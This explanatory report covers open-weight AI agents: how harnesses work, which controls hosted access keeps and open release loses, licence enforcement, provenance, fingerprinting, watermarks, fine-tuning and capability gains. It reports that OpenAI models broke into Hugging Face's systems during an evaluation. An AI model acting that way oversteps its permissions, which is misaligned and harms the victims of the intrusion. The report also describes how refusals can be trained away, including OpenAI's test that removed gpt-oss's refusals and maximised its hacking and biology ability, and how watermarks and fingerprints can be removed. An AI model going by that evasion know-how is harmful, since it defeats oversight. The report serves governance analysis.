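# Open-weight release of capable AI agents: redistribution, modification, recall and staged release

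## What is released when an AI agent is opened

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it with suitable hardware and software. The strongest open-weight models now serve as agents, which means they are connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. The alternative is closed deployment, in which the developer keeps the weights private and offers only hosted access, meaning people use the model on servers the provider controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models only this way.

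Developers have argued over whether to release model weights since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph but do little more. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues date the real change in what open models can do to the summer of 2026. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the Chinese open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, but the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, estimates that open models still trail closed ones by two to five months on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

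### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of weights, a harness, tools and computing power. The weights only determine what text comes next, given some text and, in many models, images. They are stored as a file and cannot by themselves open a document, start a program or look up what happened yesterday.

The harness, which is the software around the model, makes all that possible. It keeps a record of the task so far and sends it to the model with a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a finished answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. The tools can be anything the harness can operate, such as a command line, a web browser, a company database, or a mailbox and its password.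 Computing power means the chips that run the model.

An open-weight release includes the model's weights, and sometimes more. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, its July 2026 flagship, along with a technical report, code for running the model efficiently on many chips, and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Users still have to find the chips, connect the tools, and supply any accounts and passwords the agent will use.

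Harnesses are easy to obtain. They are ordinary software, many good ones are free, and a model from one company will often run in a harness from another. Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4-Flash model to work with Codex, the coding agent of its American competitor OpenAI. This makes a release harder to judge in advance, because the developer can test its weights only in the harnesses that exist at the time, and users will go on putting the same weights into better ones.

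### One repair by two routes

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice. With hosted access, the harness may well run on her laptop, but the weights are on the provider's servers. The harness sends the model her complaint and the list of tools, and the model responds with a request to search the code for the word "tax". The harness runs the search and returns the results. The model then asks to open two files, proposes a change, and sends a command to run the shop's tests. Two tests fail, the harness reports the failures, and a second change passes. The repair might take thirty exchanges, and each one passes the relevant code and commands through the provider.

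That traffic gives the provider four controls. It can monitor use by keeping logs and searching them for an account that is probing other people's shops instead of repairing its own. It can filter use by having a second model block dangerous requests or answers. It can ban a user or, as 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) points out, shut out whole regions. And it can withdraw the model, after which the same harness gets an error message or a different model. These controls are imperfect, because a provider sees only what crosses its servers and a banned customer may come back under another name. But all four can work while a task is still under way.

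If the programmer downloads an open-weight model instead, she loads the files with a free program such as vLLM or llama.cpp and changes one address in the harness's settings to point to her own machine. The repair can then follow the same steps as before, but no part of the exchange has to leave her own machines. The model's developer has no log of the exchange, cannot filter it, and does not learn that the repair took place. It has no account to close, and if it takes the model off its own servers, her copy still works. The download's only safeguards are those trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and further training can weaken them.

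DeepSeek's documentation for its V4 model has an entry for "acceptable use policy". The entry points to the company's terms of service for hosted access, but for the downloaded copy it gives only the MIT License, a short and very permissive software licence.

A security incident in July 2026 showed how running a model without a provider's safety filter can help a defender. OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. *开放权重模型升温 全球协同治理提速* (张, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work, so its staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. 字母榜 adds that the team used it to go through more than 17,000 of the intruders' operations. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and a group of companies that promotes them has since used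 the incident to support its case. Still, the difficulty is real, because the records of a break-in look much like the material needed to carry one out, and a filter has trouble telling a defender from an attacker. An attacker could also run GLM-5.2 on their own machines without a provider's filter.

The two routes can also be combined. Few people own a machine that can run the largest models, so others rent access from a company that does. 字母榜 reports that hosting firms including Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten began to offer Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights. Cloutier and colleagues put the traffic of Fireworks alone at more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A host of this kind has all four controls over its own customers, but the host, not Moonshot, decides whether to use them. A customer banned by one host can try another, or load the weights onto rented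 chips.

### From internal use to full publication

There are several options between keeping a model secret and offering it for public download. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman for its argument that release is a gradient and that licence terms, access to data and the cost of running a model all affect how open it is in practice.

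At the closed end, a developer uses a model only internally, as OpenAI at first did with the full GPT-2. Hosted access comes next, with all four controls in place. Hosted fine-tuning also lets customers change the model by training it further, using their own data and the provider's machines. With Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, the customer writes a simple script, the service spreads the training over many chips, and the customer can send test prompts to the model during training (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The provider can inspect the training data and test the result before anyone uses it. But the provider is less sure how the model will behave, since each customer's version differs from the one it tested.

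The developer's control drops sharply at the next step, when it releases the weights. It may send them only to vetted users, as Meta did in February 2023 when it gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied. The developer then chooses the first recipients and can bind them by contract, but it loses the four technical controls, and the arrangement lasts only as long as every recipient keeps the files private. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer choose the recipients either. In the most open release, the developer also publishes the training data and code, so others can rebuild the model or train a different one by the same method.

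A company can choose more than one point on this range. Alibaba published the weights of its earlier Qwen flagships but kept those of Qwen4-Max private in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Less than three weeks later, it published a much smaller model from the same generation. Thinking Machines Lab offers its Inkling model both as a public download and as a base for hosted fine-tuning on Tinker.

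### Open weights and open-source AI

People often call all of these downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more narrowly for AI. Its Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0 of October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish all the data, a compromise made because some training data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared.

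Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, sets a slightly stricter standard and counts a model as open source when the data themselves are available along with the weights and code. His examples are OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from EleutherAI and SmolLM from Hugging Face. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. The best-known agents meet neither standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Initiative asks for, though it does mention a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

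The missing data matter a great deal to a scientist who wants to know where a model's abilities or biases came from. Someone who wants to use an agent, for good or ill, hardly needs them, because the weights are enough to run the model and fine-tune it. Most questions about risk and control therefore depend mainly on whether the weights are published.

### The models of late 2026 and the machines they need

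Chinese companies make most of the largest open-weight agents. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and promotes it in the model card, *Kimi K3*, for research reports, computer-aided design and chip design. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same model with much more training, and its weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). GLM-5.3, which Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in August, also reuses its predecessor's base, and the extra training brought large gains in complex coding and long tasks, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. DeepSeek's V4 family began with two preview models, described in The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and had reached V4.1-Flash by October. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, noted on 20 October that MiMo-V2.6-Pro,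 from the phone maker Xiaomi, led the open models on one widely used ranking, though that was before K3.1 Pro appeared. The newest model is Alibaba's small Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode covered on 4 December in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

American and European developers are releasing open-weight models again. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which has about a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), in July. Meta followed in August with the much smaller Muse Glimmer. The start-up Reflection released Beam 1.0, which Brand and Lambert call the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

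Nearly all large open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, which is why they need so much memory. The network consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to SemiAnalysis. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes, but all the experts have to stay in fast memory because the selection changes from token to token. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, every billion parameters take up half a gigabyte.

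| Model | All parameters | Active per token | Memory for the weights at four bits | Source for the sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | about 1,400 GB | *Kimi K3* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | about 800 GB | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | about 276 GB | Brand and Lambert |
| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 23 billion | about 250 GB | Brand and Lambert |
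| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | about 18 GB | TechNode |

The record of the task also needs memory, and a long task can need a lot of it. Even the best data-centre chips hold only a few hundred gigabytes each, so Kimi K3 needs a server with several of them. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, though anyone with a credit card can rent one by the hour. Muse Glimmer is far smaller, with 30 billion parameters, and runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026).

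What people do with these models depends partly on that difference in size. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the small model for coding, document analysis and personal assistants, for which users may prefer to keep their files on their own machines. Companies fine-tune open-weight models on their own data and run them on infrastructure they control, which gives them more say over costs, according to Axios. Download counts are a poor guide to how these models are used, because a hosting company needs to download Kimi K3 only once to serve it to all its customers. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1 percent of all downloads to date, and those under a billion, most of them too small to be useful agents, account for 83 percent, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

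## Permissive licences and the spread of copies

The MIT License lets a hosting company that downloads DeepSeek's V4 serve it to all its customers, change it and sell the changed version. The licence is under two hundred words long and was written for ordinary software. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces the grant as it appears in a licence built on the MIT text. Anyone who obtains a copy may, free of charge, use, change, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense or sell it. The MIT License's only condition is that whoever passes on a copy, or a substantial part of one, must include the copyright line and the text of the permission. The rest is a disclaimer, which Wind River's *Modified MIT License* also carries. The software comes "as is", with no promise that it works, suits any purpose or respects other people's rights, and its makers accept no liability for damage.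 If an agent built on V4 wipes a company's database, the licence gives the company no claim against DeepSeek.

Apache 2.0, the other common permissive licence, is longer but broadly similar. Someone who redistributes a model under it must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark any files they have changed. It also contains a disclaimer and adds a patent licence, which ends for a user who sues over patents in the software.

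Neither licence restricts what people do with a model, and Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* why a developer cannot easily add a restriction. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against any field of activity, so no licence it approves can rule out weapons research, for example. Apache 2.0 also lists everything a redistributor must do, and the list does not include obeying a separate usage policy. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, but it released most of the Qwen models in the paper's sample under Apache 2.0. Their model cards did not mention the policy, so a user who ignored it would have a good defence.

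### Limits on use and limits on scale

Developers who want more control write their own licences. The OpenRAIL family (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License) came out of BigScience, the research collaboration that built the 2022 language model BLOOM. These licences allow copying, modification and sale but ban a list of uses, such as harassment, and anyone who redistributes the model must impose the same bans.

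Meta's Llama licences combine a use policy with commercial terms. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission. The Llama 2 licence also barred people from using the model's output to improve rival language models. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama", as Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

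The licence published with *Kimi K3* starts from the MIT grant and adds restrictions that are mostly commercial. Its only added rule about conduct is that use must comply with the law. The main restriction applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which let third parties run or fine-tune a language model with real control over what goes into it. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 or a derivative. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the name "Kimi K3". Both rules exempt purely internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or a host it has certified.

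The revenue test counts everything the group earns, including revenue unrelated to K3. In *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*, 周 (2026) gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models and owes Moonshot nothing. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue could need a deal on the day it starts hosting K3. According to the technology newsletter Interconnected, the threshold is "comically low" and almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over it. That may be less true in China, where the largest independent seller of model access took in only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to 周.

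Other Chinese developers have split on whether to restrict commercial use. Alibaba put a revenue threshold on its flagship Qwen3.8-Max but left the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. MiniMax banned commercial use of M2.7, then switched to a $20 million threshold for M3. DeepSeek and Z.ai kept the MIT License for V4-Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash.

Whether bans on particular uses are becoming more common depends on whether one counts models or downloads. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that RAIL licences grew from 1 percent of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24 percent of 174,163 in January 2024. Much of the growth came from image generators that followed Stable Diffusion. By 2025 the RAIL share had fallen to 12.1 percent of almost 650,000, against 61.5 percent for open-source licences, according to *New Tools are Needed for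 Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licences with use policies have been gaining on unrestricted ones in downloads. Among the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 percent had permissive licences and 21.2 percent had a use policy.

### Would a ban on misuse stop anyone?

The argument for use restrictions is that the threat of a lawsuit deters misuse. If a licence forbids fraud, a fraudster who uses the model breaks the licence and the developer can sue. Meta relied on a similar argument in 2024, when it cited Llama 2's use policy in response to a US government question about open models in areas such as health care and criminal justice. The argument works only if the developer can find the offender, get them before a court and win a worthwhile remedy, and if the offender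 cares about being sued.

People who breach a model's licence are hard to find without a provider's logs, though easier when they advertise. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open image models to make fake intimate pictures. Almost all licences for open image models ban such pictures, but Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued the people making them. The city's suit relied on California's business law rather than on the licences.

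Jurisdiction is a further obstacle. An offender may live in a country whose courts will not enforce a foreign judgment, and a licence may not specify where disputes should be heard. Kimi K3's licence names no governing law or court, so if Moonshot sued to stop a user in Brazil, it might take a year just to settle which country's courts should hear the case.

Copyright would be the developer's best way to enforce a licence, because it applies to anyone who makes a copy, but it may not cover weights. The developer would then have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the terms, but someone who gets the same file from a stranger's page may never see them. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

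Even a valid contract can be unenforceable in the United States if it amounts to a private copyright over something that copyright law leaves free. Federal courts disagree about when that happens. A 1996 appeals ruling, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, upheld a contract term barring commercial use of a database, while a 2022 ruling rejected the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses have a better chance of being enforced than bans on building competing models, because they concern harm rather than copying. Even a developer that wins in court might gain little, because the losses from a stranger's misuse of a model it gave away are hard to quantify and an injunction does not delete the file.

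Someone running a fraud already risks prison, so the threat of a civil suit from a software company adds little deterrence. They can also avoid use restrictions by choosing a model of similar ability under the MIT License. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms.

Licence terms have more influence over companies with lawyers, assets and a reputation. Moonshot's revenue clause has already led to negotiations with large companies. 周 reports talks with DigitalOcean and Microsoft about revenue shares of up to 30 percent, although these had not produced significant confirmed revenue by late August. A ban on certain uses probably works similarly. A legal department that reads it may tell the product team to drop a feature or pick another model, and a hosting company can cite it when closing a customer's account. How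 much misuse this prevents is unknown, and Chae and colleagues list measuring it as future work.

### Does anyone own the weights?

A software licence normally works because the developer holds the copyright and can set conditions on copying. It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights.

American copyright law requires a human author. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning probably applies to weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are more or less a procedure for turning an input into an output.

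A developer could argue that copyright protects weights because it protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that hardly anyone can read. An American appeals court held in 1983 that compiled software is covered. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a person wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. A developer could also claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but most of that data belongs to other people, and the claim would help the authors who are suing AI companies for copying their work. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but users can run the model with other software.

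The answer may differ elsewhere. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that a *sui generis* right, like the one European law gives people who invest in building databases, could protect weights, including fine-tuned ones. In China, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled in March 2025 on a model that Douyin, TikTok's sister app, used to transform images. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the court refused copyright protection but found that the company behind a rival app had competed unfairly. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) calls it the first Chinese ruling to treat a model's structure and parameters as a protected competitive interest. This protection is useful against a business rival but seems unlikely to reach a hobbyist or a criminal gang.

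If copyright does not cover model weights, the MIT License's requirement that copies include its notice would be as hard to enforce as OpenRAIL's use restrictions. Ordinary users would lose little, since they would not need permission to copy the weights.

### Following Kimi K3 from page to product

Moonshot's own page provides the weights with the copyright line, the permission and the revenue rules. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Another account's copy of *Kimi K3* has the weights, Moonshot's introduction and a link to the licence.

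Suppose a hobbyist compresses the model by storing each number less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper machine, and uploads the result. The upload should include the copyright and permission notice, as well as the rule for large hosts, because that rule covers derivatives. On Hugging Face, the hobbyist can also name the base model in a field, which places the new version in K3's family tree. But all of this depends on the hobbyist copying a text file and filling in the field. The compressed file has different contents, so a checksum of Moonshot's original will not match it.

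A second person then merges this version with someone else's K3 derivative, fine-tuned for legal work, by averaging the two models' weights. The merged model should carry both parents' notices, and K3's revenue rule still formally applies. If the uploader labels the model "MIT", however, the label hides that rule. The wrong label does not cancel any copyright Moonshot may have, but Moonshot may have only a contract to rely on, and the next person to download the model never agreed to it.

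Finally, a small company puts the merged model on its servers and sells access under a new name. Its customers never receive a copy of the weights, so the duty to include a notice with each copy doesn't apply to them. If the company earns less than $20 million a year, it needs no agreement with Moonshot and does not have to display K3's name. A victim of misuse might trace the text to this company, but only the company's own records would connect the text to K3.

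### How often the terms get lost

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. The other 128 therefore all depended on what the uploaders of those two models had carried over from IBM's release.

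Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent models and their derivatives across the platform and found that the licence label changed in 14.98 percent of them, mostly from restrictive to permissive. Models under Google's Gemma terms, which ban certain uses and require redistributors to pass on the agreement, most often became models labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT. Model cards also got shorter, with a parent's about twice as long as its derivative's on average.

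The losses look worse where models enter applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared licences along 362,424 links between models and software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It counted 35.5 percent as violations, mostly cases where a project under a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one. Only 0.4 percent of projects using such models kept an AI-specific licence. The violation rate depends heavily on how a conflict is defined, and a European Commission compatibility tool that takes little account of AI licences put it at 3.2 percent.

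A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked for the licence text itself and traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, 95.8 percent lacked the full text and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Among 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organisations, only seven had both. Even when a model included both, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75 percent) preserved its notice.

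Jewitt and colleagues warn that a missing licence text could leave later users without valid permission, though this is a much smaller worry if copyright does not cover weights. The 5.75 percent figure also probably overstates the number of broken licences. The audit identified applications by searching for code that loads a model by name, which often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. An application that contains no copy of the model may have no duty to include its notice. Still, a product's licence files usually do not identify the model it uses.

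### What platforms can remove and what marks can trace

A hosting platform can delete a model's page, restrict who may download it or suspend the uploader. In 2022, Hugging Face first restricted access to GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, and then disabled downloads. Chae and colleagues would like platforms to remove or delist models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. They also suggest that users flag violations.

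Developers can also ask platforms to remove copies, but the usual American procedure depends on copyright. If an uploader contests a request, the platform can restore the material unless the complainant sues, which is awkward for a company that may not own a copyright. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub takedown requests over unofficial copies of LLaMA. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as copies multiplied and people disputed its requests. Even a successful request removes only the copy on that platform.

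Copies are also hard to trace, because Hugging Face's family trees rely on what uploaders declare. Only 29.6 percent of the 1.9 million models that Jewitt and colleagues started from named a base model. Chae and colleagues propose cryptographically signed model cards and records that pass automatically from a model to its derivatives. A signature can prove that a card or file is exactly what the developer published, but it cannot authenticate a compressed or fine-tuned version, whose uploader can leave out the old record.

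Investigators can also examine the model itself. If they have both models' files, they can compare the weights, since a lightly fine-tuned model stays numerically close to its parent. If the suspect model is only available as a hosted service, the original developer may be able to use a fingerprint. Before release, the developer trains the model to answer a secret, meaningless prompt with a particular phrase, then later sends that prompt to the service and checks for the phrase. Fingerprints can survive some fine-tuning, but further training may erase them, and a host can filter out the answer.

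Watermarks are added to a model's output, for example as a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The software that runs the model often adds this pattern, so a person running their own copy can switch it off. A California law tries to prevent this by requiring developers to make licensees keep such marks working, and to revoke the licence of anyone who does not, but a copy of the weights runs just as well without a licence.

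## How modification changes abilities and safeguards

A hobbyist who compresses Kimi K3 wants the same model to run on a cheaper machine, but most other people who change an open-weight model want it to behave differently. A company may adapt it to one job, such as sorting customer complaints. A developer with a lot of computing power may try to raise its general ability, so that it does better even on tasks it wasn't trained on. Someone whose requests the model refuses may want to weaken its safeguards. One round of training can do all three, sometimes by accident, but these changes differ enormously in cost and in how they affect risk.

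People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, someone collects prompts and the responses they want. A program measures how improbable each response is under the model and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. Each adjustment is called a step, and a run may take from a few dozen to many thousands of steps. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the attempt, and training makes whatever worked more likely, so this method needs no ready-made responses. It suits agents because checking that a repaired program passes its tests is often easier than writing out the ideal way to repair it.

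Fine-tuning does not have to update all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The thin matrices can be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. This training takes far less memory and produces a small file that people can share and attach to their own copy of the model.

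### Adapting a model to a job

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It later fine-tuned gpt-oss into a set of classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard. A website's operator writes down the site's rules, and the classifier reads them together with a user's post and judges whether the post breaks them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites gpt-oss-safeguard and other defensive tools as examples of useful fine-tuning.

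Thinking Machines also mentions the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws in software. That is a good use of an open model, but it also shows how blurred the categories are, because training a model to find flaws so it can repair them makes it better at finding flaws whatever the purpose.

### Seven weeks of extra training

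GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of a developer raising a model's general ability without training a new one from scratch. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of words, which produces the base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 in a post titled "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to the technology firm noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai wrote in the post that "scaling post-training is all we did" and that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had come out on 22 June.

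The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores for both versions.

| Test | What the agent has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Multi-step tasks at a command line | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder tasks of the same kind | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug in a real program | 77.2% | 84.5% |
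| ExploitGym, two hours | Turn flaws into working attacks | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% |

How large the improvement looks depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was already near the top on the older version of Terminal-Bench and had little room to rise, but on the harder version the score went up sixfold. The highest score on the harder version in Z.ai's table is 34.6, from a closed American model. Security results also vary by test. The score rose by only seven points on CyberGym, which only tests making a program crash. On the two tests that also require building an attack, the score more than doubled on one and more than tripled on the other.

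The extra post-training was mostly reinforcement learning. In a post quoted in Lambert's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai credits "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a container with a broken program and a script that checks whether the model has fixed it. Constellation Research quotes another passage from the post, in which Z.ai describes moving from coding exercises towards "real units of expert work", modelled on how engineers and researchers do their jobs. The improvement on exam questions, which have little to do with repairing software, suggests the training did more than prepare the model for one kind of test.

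Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, and a developer can make its own model look better than it is. Lambert writes that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. He expects GLM-5.3 to be good at a narrower range of tasks than its closed American rivals, but he regards the scores as genuine. KrASIA reports that FrontierSWE, an outside ranking of models on difficult software projects, also put GLM-5.3 second and GLM-5.2 fifth. The sixfold jump may exaggerate the improvement a user would notice, but the improvement was clearly large.

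GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT License, so another company could have done the same. It would have needed skilled engineers, many chips and a large stock of environments, far more than a hobbyist has. But Lambert describes a growing trade in environments, in which American data companies sell to Chinese developers, so a company can now buy some of what it would once have had to build.

### The harness and the clock

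An agent can also improve without any change to its weights. In Z.ai's ExploitGym results, Kimi K3 solved 36 of the 869 tasks with a limit of two hours per task and 70 with six hours, while GLM-5.3 went from 105 to 130. Z.ai counted time based on the speed at which hosts typically run each model, about 40 tokens a second for K3 and 115 for GLM-5.3, so K3 did much less work in the same time. A host with faster chips could therefore have raised K3's two-hour score.

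An agent's success also depends on how much information its harness gives the model. CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much the agent is told about the bug before it starts. In the benchmark's own paper, cited by noze, GPT-4.1 running in a single harness succeeded on 3.45 percent of tasks with the least information and 17.12 percent with the most. A harness that gathers such information by itself, for example by searching a project's past bug reports, could raise an agent's success rate part of the way from the lower figure to the higher one.

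Neither comparison shows what better harness software adds when time and information stay the same. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They had the model propose several possible actions at each point in a hacking task and then pick the best one. Neither this nor any other method they added to reinforcement learning, such as training on another model's successful attempts, raised scores by more than four percentage points. A web browser hardly helped with hacking either. The agent did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases and found something useful in only 4 percent. In biology, however, the browser was one of the two main reasons scores rose.

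A harness seems to help most when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a fact or more time, and least when the model is bad at the task itself. But the harnesses in the OpenAI study were simple. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed gains like those in other work, where a lead agent delegated parts of a task to helpers and did better.

### Why a release-day score is a floor

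Suppose S(w, h) is the score that weights w achieve in harness h on some fixed test. On the day of release, the developer measures S(w₀, h₀), using the original weights and the best harness it has. A year later, the risk depends on the highest S(w, h) across w₀, all the versions people have derived from it, and all the harnesses that exist by then. People can still use the original weights with the old harness, so this maximum cannot be lower than the release-day score, even though many derivatives will be worse than the original.

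GLM-5.2 shows how much a model's maximum score can rise. An assessor who ran Terminal-Bench 3.0 on it in June would have got a score of around 5 percent, but by mid-August the same base model could reach 28 percent. The June score would have been correct, but only for one version of the weights in one harness.

The floor applies only to the test score, which may overstate the model's usefulness in practice if the developer trained it on similar tasks. It also doesn't show how much higher later versions will score, which depends on who wants to improve the model and how much they can spend. A developer can reduce this uncertainty only by trying to improve the model before publishing the weights, including by making changes it would not want others to make.

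### Testing the model an attacker might build

Anyone with modest skills and a small budget can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals. Testing how often the model refuses dangerous requests therefore reveals little about what people could do with it, but Wallace and colleagues note that earlier open releases had mostly reported tests of this kind. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI built and tested a modified version of the kind it feared others would make.

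The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good data, and up to several million dollars for computing time, but unable to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that rarely refused requests. Then they used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking.

In biology, the model's scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, OpenAI's strongest closed reasoning model at the time, on all but one of the company's internal tests, and led by a point on the other. It was also worse than human experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold, the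 point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

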